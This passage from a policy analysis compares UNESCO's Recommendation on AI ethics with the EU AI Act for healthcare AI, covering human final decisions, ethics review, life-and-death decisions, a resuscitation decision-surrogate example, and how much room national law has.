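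| Privacy and consent | "Informed consent" to the analysis of personal data | Leaves the matter to the GDPR | Recommendation |
| Human oversight | Humans "always" take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment | People can "effectively" oversee the system | Recommendation on who decides, AI Act on how to make oversight work |
| Transparency to patients | People should be "fully informed" when AI informs a decision | Notice and "clear and meaningful explanations", for listed uses | Recommendation |
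| Impact assessment | Covers "benefits, concerns and risks" of AI systems | Covers "specific risks of harm", for listed uses | Recommendation |
| Accountability and redress | Harms should be "investigated and redressed" | Incident reports, complaints and fines | Recommendation on redress, AI Act on penalties |
| Environmental effects | Assess the "direct and indirect environmental impact" | Voluntary codes on "environmental sustainability" | Recommendation |

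The Recommendation is stricter on most subjects, probably in part because governments agree more easily to strict wording that does not bind them.

**Safety.** The difference matters most for a triage tool that is not a medical device. Its maker could meet the AI Act's accuracy requirement without showing that patients do better. Paragraph 122 of the Recommendation calls for medical proof, but leaves the standard of proof to each country.

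**Bias.** The AI Act is stricter because it specifies what makers must examine and gives them a legal basis for using sensitive data. UNESCO's questionnaire usefully adds a question about whether the developer tested the system on people who belong to several groups at once, such as older women from an ethnic minority. Neither text sets a maximum gap between groups. Ahmad suggests auditing decision surrogates to check that outcomes differ by less than 5% between groups, but this target is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning against forcing equal rates of do-not-resuscitate orders.

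**Consent.** The Recommendation's consent rule is stricter than the GDPR, which lets hospitals process health data to provide care without asking for consent. It is less clear how much patients would gain from the rule, since signing a form gives them little control if they don't understand what the software does with their scans. *Responsible AI Healthcare and Neurotechnology Governance* (Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the World Health Organization, in its guidance on health AI, stresses that truly informed consent is becoming less feasible.

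**Redress.** Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. This right is not limited to listed uses. A woman whose mammogram the software misread could therefore complain about a suspected breach, but not about the misreading itself. UNESCO's questionnaire prompts a hospital to go further by naming the person who reviews complaints, setting a deadline and allowing appeals.

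Neither text entitles a patient to compensation. *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026), by Portugal's National Council of Ethics for the Life Sciences, the Spanish Bioethics Committee and the Italian Committee for Bioethics, notes that the Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in October 2025. The paper proposes that the hospital should normally pay first and then recover the money from the manufacturer. It also sees a weakness in product liability law, which traditionally treats a product as defective if it is unsafe, so software that overlooks a tumour may count as inaccurate rather than defective.

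**Environment.** UNESCO's questions cover a system's electricity use, the manufacture of its hardware and what happens to old equipment. The answers would hardly matter for a small sepsis model, but would matter more for a decision surrogate that needs a large language model trained separately for every patient. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, but doesn't require hospitals to consider it.

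### Who takes the final decision

Under paragraph 123(e) of the Recommendation, a human must make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. The AI Act requires only that the maker enable human oversight (Article 14) and that the hospital assign competent people to it (Article 26). A hospital could meet both articles and still let software decide routine cases, as long as someone could intervene.

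The Act does not require a doctor to confirm an AI system's diagnosis, but it has a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, Article 14(5) prohibits acting on a match from such software until two people have separately confirmed it.

UNESCO's "always" is hard to follow literally. Voeneky and colleagues describe a self-learning system that monitors people with diabetes and delivers insulin without waiting for approval. Every dose is a treatment decision, and the device would be useless if a doctor had to confirm each one. If the doctor makes the final decision by prescribing the device and setting its limits, then a clinic that uses Vara's software to clear normal mammograms could also say that its radiologists made the final decision when they chose to let the software do so.

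The better distinction is how soon someone would notice an error. A person with an insulin pump can check their blood sugar and correct a wrong dose the same day, while nobody may look again at a wrongly cleared mammogram until the next screening round, perhaps two years later. It would be reasonable to let doctors delegate repeated decisions only when mistakes would be noticed in time to correct them, but neither the Recommendation nor the AI Act contains such a test.

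The GDPR narrows the difference. Voeneky and colleagues read Article 22 as requiring that a human make at least the final decision. But Article 22 has exceptions, including one for explicit consent, while paragraph 123(e) of the Recommendation has none.

The three bioethics committees repeat UNESCO's rule almost word for word, but they also explain why a human decision can be an empty formality. A doctor who overrules certified, highly accurate software and turns out to be wrong may be liable and cannot shift the cost to the manufacturer, so agreeing with the software is safer. The committees therefore want doctors to see enough of the system's reasoning to challenge it, which they call "Human-in-the-Reasoning".

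That may help less than they hope, since explanations did not significantly help the clinicians who received biased AI advice in the American experiment. Paragraph 123(e) is worded more strictly than Article 14, but a doctor who clicks "accept" on every suggestion arguably complies with it. Article 14 at least requires makers to address automation bias.

### Ethics review before clinical use

Paragraph 123(f) of the Recommendation calls for an ethical research committee to review AI systems before clinical use "where necessary". The AI Act has no equivalent. Article 60, on testing in real-world conditions, leaves existing requirements for ethical review in place but does not create new ones.

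EU law requires ethics review mainly for research. Under the MDR, a clinical investigation cannot go ahead if an ethics committee has issued a negative opinion that is valid for the whole country. A decision surrogate in class III would normally need such an investigation, so a committee would review the study plan. It would consider whether the study treated its participants properly, not whether hospitals should use the product afterwards. A surrogate that was not a medical device might reach patients without any ethics committee having seen it.

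UNESCO's questionnaire does not fully reflect paragraph 123(f) either. It asks whether a board, committee or person is responsible for reviewing ethical issues, but not whether a committee examined the system before its first use. A hospital with an ethics committee could therefore answer yes even if that committee had not examined the system.

Ahmad proposes ethics oversight of a surrogate's recommendations and a formal review whenever someone contests one. The review makes sense if the family and doctors have days to decide about a ventilator, but it cannot work when a heart has just stopped. A committee would need to set the conditions for such emergencies in advance.

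The three bioethics committees adopted UNESCO's rule on final decisions but did not recommend ethics review before clinical use. Reviewing every clinical system would overload ethics committees, many of whose members know more about consent forms than about training data. A government could keep the work manageable by interpreting "where necessary" to require review only when a system informs irreversible decisions about patients who cannot consent. This would cover decision surrogates but not transcription software or most mammogram readers.

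### Life-and-death decisions

Under paragraph 36 of the Recommendation, people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI. The AI Act has no equivalent provision, even among its banned practices.

The reach of UNESCO's rule depends on what counts as ceding a decision. A nurse who follows a triage ranking has not formally given up the decision, even if the last patient on the list dies. UNESCO's questionnaire covers a broad range of grave decisions, and gives "determining medical treatments" as an example of an irreversible or life-and-death effect. If a team answers that its system has such an effect, it must look to the Recommendation's requirement of "final human determination".

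An absolute ban would be a mistake. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, and a patient would die waiting for a doctor to approve the shock. If a manufacturer used AI to improve the detection, few people would want a human to make the decision instead. The words "as a rule" allow for such exceptions.

The defibrillator acts to keep the patient alive, and an unnecessary shock is painful but seldom fatal. Software that writes a do-not-resuscitate order directs staff to let the patient die, and its worst error kills someone who wanted to live. Paragraph 36 does not distinguish between the two, but governments could when they apply it, by allowing automation more readily when it preserves the chance to reconsider.

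The GDPR's limits on automated decisions mostly produce the result UNESCO wants when orders are fully automatic, but they are less certain to do so when a doctor signs whatever the software proposes.

### One decision surrogate under both texts

Suppose a public hospital wants to buy a decision surrogate that uses patients' records and emails to estimate whether they would refuse resuscitation. Doctors would see the estimate before deciding. It is unclear whether the product is a medical device, so the table shows the AI Act's duties both if it is a high-risk device and if it is not high-risk.

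| Question based on UNESCO's questionnaire | If high-risk as a device | If not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Could the hospital achieve its aim without AI? | No duty to consider this | No duty |
| Could the effects be irreversible or fatal? | Maker must assess and reduce risks (Article 9) | No duty |
| Did the developer test it on different groups? | Maker must examine the data for bias (Article 10) | No duty |
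| Does a person review the output before it takes effect? | Maker must enable oversight and hospital must assign it (Articles 14 and 26) | No duty |
| Might staff rely on it too much? | Maker must help overseers stay aware of automation bias (Article 14) | General AI literacy only (Article 4) |
| Will those affected know that AI informed the decision? | Only if they interact with the software directly (Article 50) | Same |
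| Can someone appeal? | No, but they can complain of a breach (Article 85) | Same, with few duties to breach |

The first question could change the hospital's plans. Many patients arrive for planned operations and can still speak, so staff could ask them on admission what they would want if something went wrong. The hospital would then need the surrogate only for people who arrive unconscious. The AI Act would not lead the hospital to compare these options, even if the product were high-risk.

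The questionnaire also asks who has the least power to influence the system, which here is the unconscious patient. The hospital could consult people who have recovered from strokes and relatives who have made such decisions for others.

UNESCO asks the team to rate each possible harm by its gravity, how many people it affects and for how long, whether it can be repaired, and how likely it is. If the software wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse treatment and she dies, the gravity is "catastrophic", a level that includes loss of the right to life, and the chance of repair is "very low". If it wrongly predicts that a patient would want treatment, she may suffer for days or weeks before her doctors stop it, and the team might rate that harm "serious".

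Likelihood is harder to rate. If the software gives 100 patients an 80% probability of refusing resuscitation, and its probabilities are reliable, about 20 of those patients would have wanted resuscitation. UNESCO's scale runs from "improbable" to "highly" probable without any numbers, so one team could rate this error low and another medium. On the form, the team also lists which extreme cases would justify stopping the system at once. A sensible answer would be any case in which the software predicted a refusal and the doctors then found a directive in which the patient requested treatment.

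If the surrogate is high-risk, the AI Act provides for much better checks on the answers than UNESCO's Recommendation does. A hospital can complete UNESCO's form by copying the maker's claims, but under the Act a notified body can test them. The Act also requires the maker to keep monitoring the product after the sale. The team completing UNESCO's form is supposed to revisit its answers at regular intervals, but there is no consequence if it forgets.

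The questionnaire and the AI Act could both miss what Ahmad calls the "frozen self", in which software presents a patient's old values as current ones. For example, an email from 1990 may be genuine and relevant but out of date. Ahmad proposes dating each statement of a patient's wishes and letting patients update them. Neither the questionnaire nor the Act specifically requires this, though a careful maker could include it in its risk management.

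If the surrogate is not classified as high-risk, nearly all the AI Act's checks no longer apply, while UNESCO's questions stay the same. The Recommendation is most useful in that case, but the hospital is free to ignore it. Moving medical devices to Section B would have a similar effect on a surrogate that is a device, unless legislators put equivalent duties in the device rules.

### Ways to join the two

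Procurement is the easiest route, because UNESCO designed its questionnaire mainly for public buyers. A hospital that does not yet know what the product will look like can answer the questions on purpose and proportionality itself and send most of the others to the bidders. It can consider their replies when choosing the winner and write the important ones into the contract. EU procurement law allows such criteria if they relate to the purchase and treat bidders equally.

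For a surrogate that is not high-risk, the contract could require several things that the AI Act would not:

- test results for different groups of patients;
- logs of each estimate and of what the doctor then did;
- links from each estimate to the passages on which it relies;
- notice before the maker changes the underlying model;
- no function that writes orders into a patient's record.

The hospital could sue over a breach of these terms, but the patient normally could not, because she is not a party to the contract. A small hospital may also have little power to negotiate with a large supplier, and procurement terms do not cover software that a hospital builds for itself.

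**Ethics committees** can fill that last gap, since a hospital can require its own developers to get their approval. The committee should review the system once before use and again after major changes. It would be most useful for settling moral choices that engineers might otherwise make without anyone noticing, such as how certain a predicted refusal must be before doctors see it. The committee needs the power to refuse approval, because advice that managers can ignore would add little to the questionnaire.

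Hospitals could save work by combining their impact assessments. The Omnibus already lets them refer to their data protection assessment in the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. A hospital could put both in one file and add UNESCO's questions on alternatives to AI, the people affected and the environment. It could do the same for a surrogate or a mammogram reader, for which Article 27 requires no assessment. UNESCO encourages public bodies to publish the completed assessment, which would let patients' groups check it.

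The combined file could become a long form that nobody reads. UNESCO lets teams match the level of detail to a project's scale and likely effects, so a hospital could answer a dozen questions for a transcription tool and all of them for a decision surrogate. The file would still depend on the hospital's honesty unless an authority or outside expert reviewed it.

**National health law** is the only one of these routes that can give every patient in a country enforceable rights. Of the three countries covered by the bioethics committees' opinion, Italy has gone furthest, and Portugal and Spain had no comparable law in force when the opinion was published in May 2026. The committees report that Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 reserves the final decision for the healthcare professional, gives patients a right to know about the use of AI in their care and prohibits discriminatory selection for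 treatment. The law also requires periodic checks of AI systems used in healthcare. These provisions come close to paragraphs 38 and 123 of the Recommendation. They give an Italian woman whose mammogram is read by software a right to information that she would not have under the AI Act.

### What member states may still add

Member states cannot simply copy the Recommendation into national law. According to recital 1 of the AI Act, they may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. One such authorisation, Article 2(11) in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, lets states adopt rules more favourable to workers. There is no equivalent paragraph for patients.

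Member states still keep considerable freedom over medical care. Article 168(7) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to respect their responsibility for organising and delivering it. The MDR does not affect national law on health services, including rules on which professionals may use certain devices. Article 26(3) of the AI Act preserves other duties that national law places on deployers. In recital 9, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, legislators also accepted national laws that limit the use of certain AI systems to serve other legitimate public interests.

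The table applies these rules to some possible measures. The answers are predictions, because the boundary between regulating care and regulating AI is unsettled.

| National measure | Compatible with EU law? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only a doctor may enter a do-not-resuscitate order | Very probably | Regulates medical practice, whatever the technology |
| Patients must consent before AI analyses their health data | Probably | Article 9(4) of the GDPR allows further conditions on health data |
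| Doctors must tell patients when AI contributed to a diagnosis | Probably | Part of the doctor's duty to inform, though specific to AI |
| An ethics committee must approve each decision surrogate before hospitals use it | Uncertain | Regulates care, but could become a second approval of the product |
| Makers must pass a national accuracy test before selling high-risk medical AI | Probably not | EU law already sets the conditions for sale |

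Recital 9 gives labour law and the protection of minors as examples of national law that the Act should not affect, but only where those laws "are not specific to AI systems". Italy's law is specific to AI, so this exception might not cover it. Italy's best defence is that the law regulates doctors and hospitals rather than the products they buy.

A government that wants UNESCO's protections can reduce the risk by writing laws that don't mention AI. For example, a law could allow only a doctor to make a do-not-resuscitate order, and only after looking for the patient's statements and consulting the family. That law would bind a hospital whether the proposal came from software, a checklist or a colleague. It would also apply to a decision surrogate that was neither a medical device nor high-risk.
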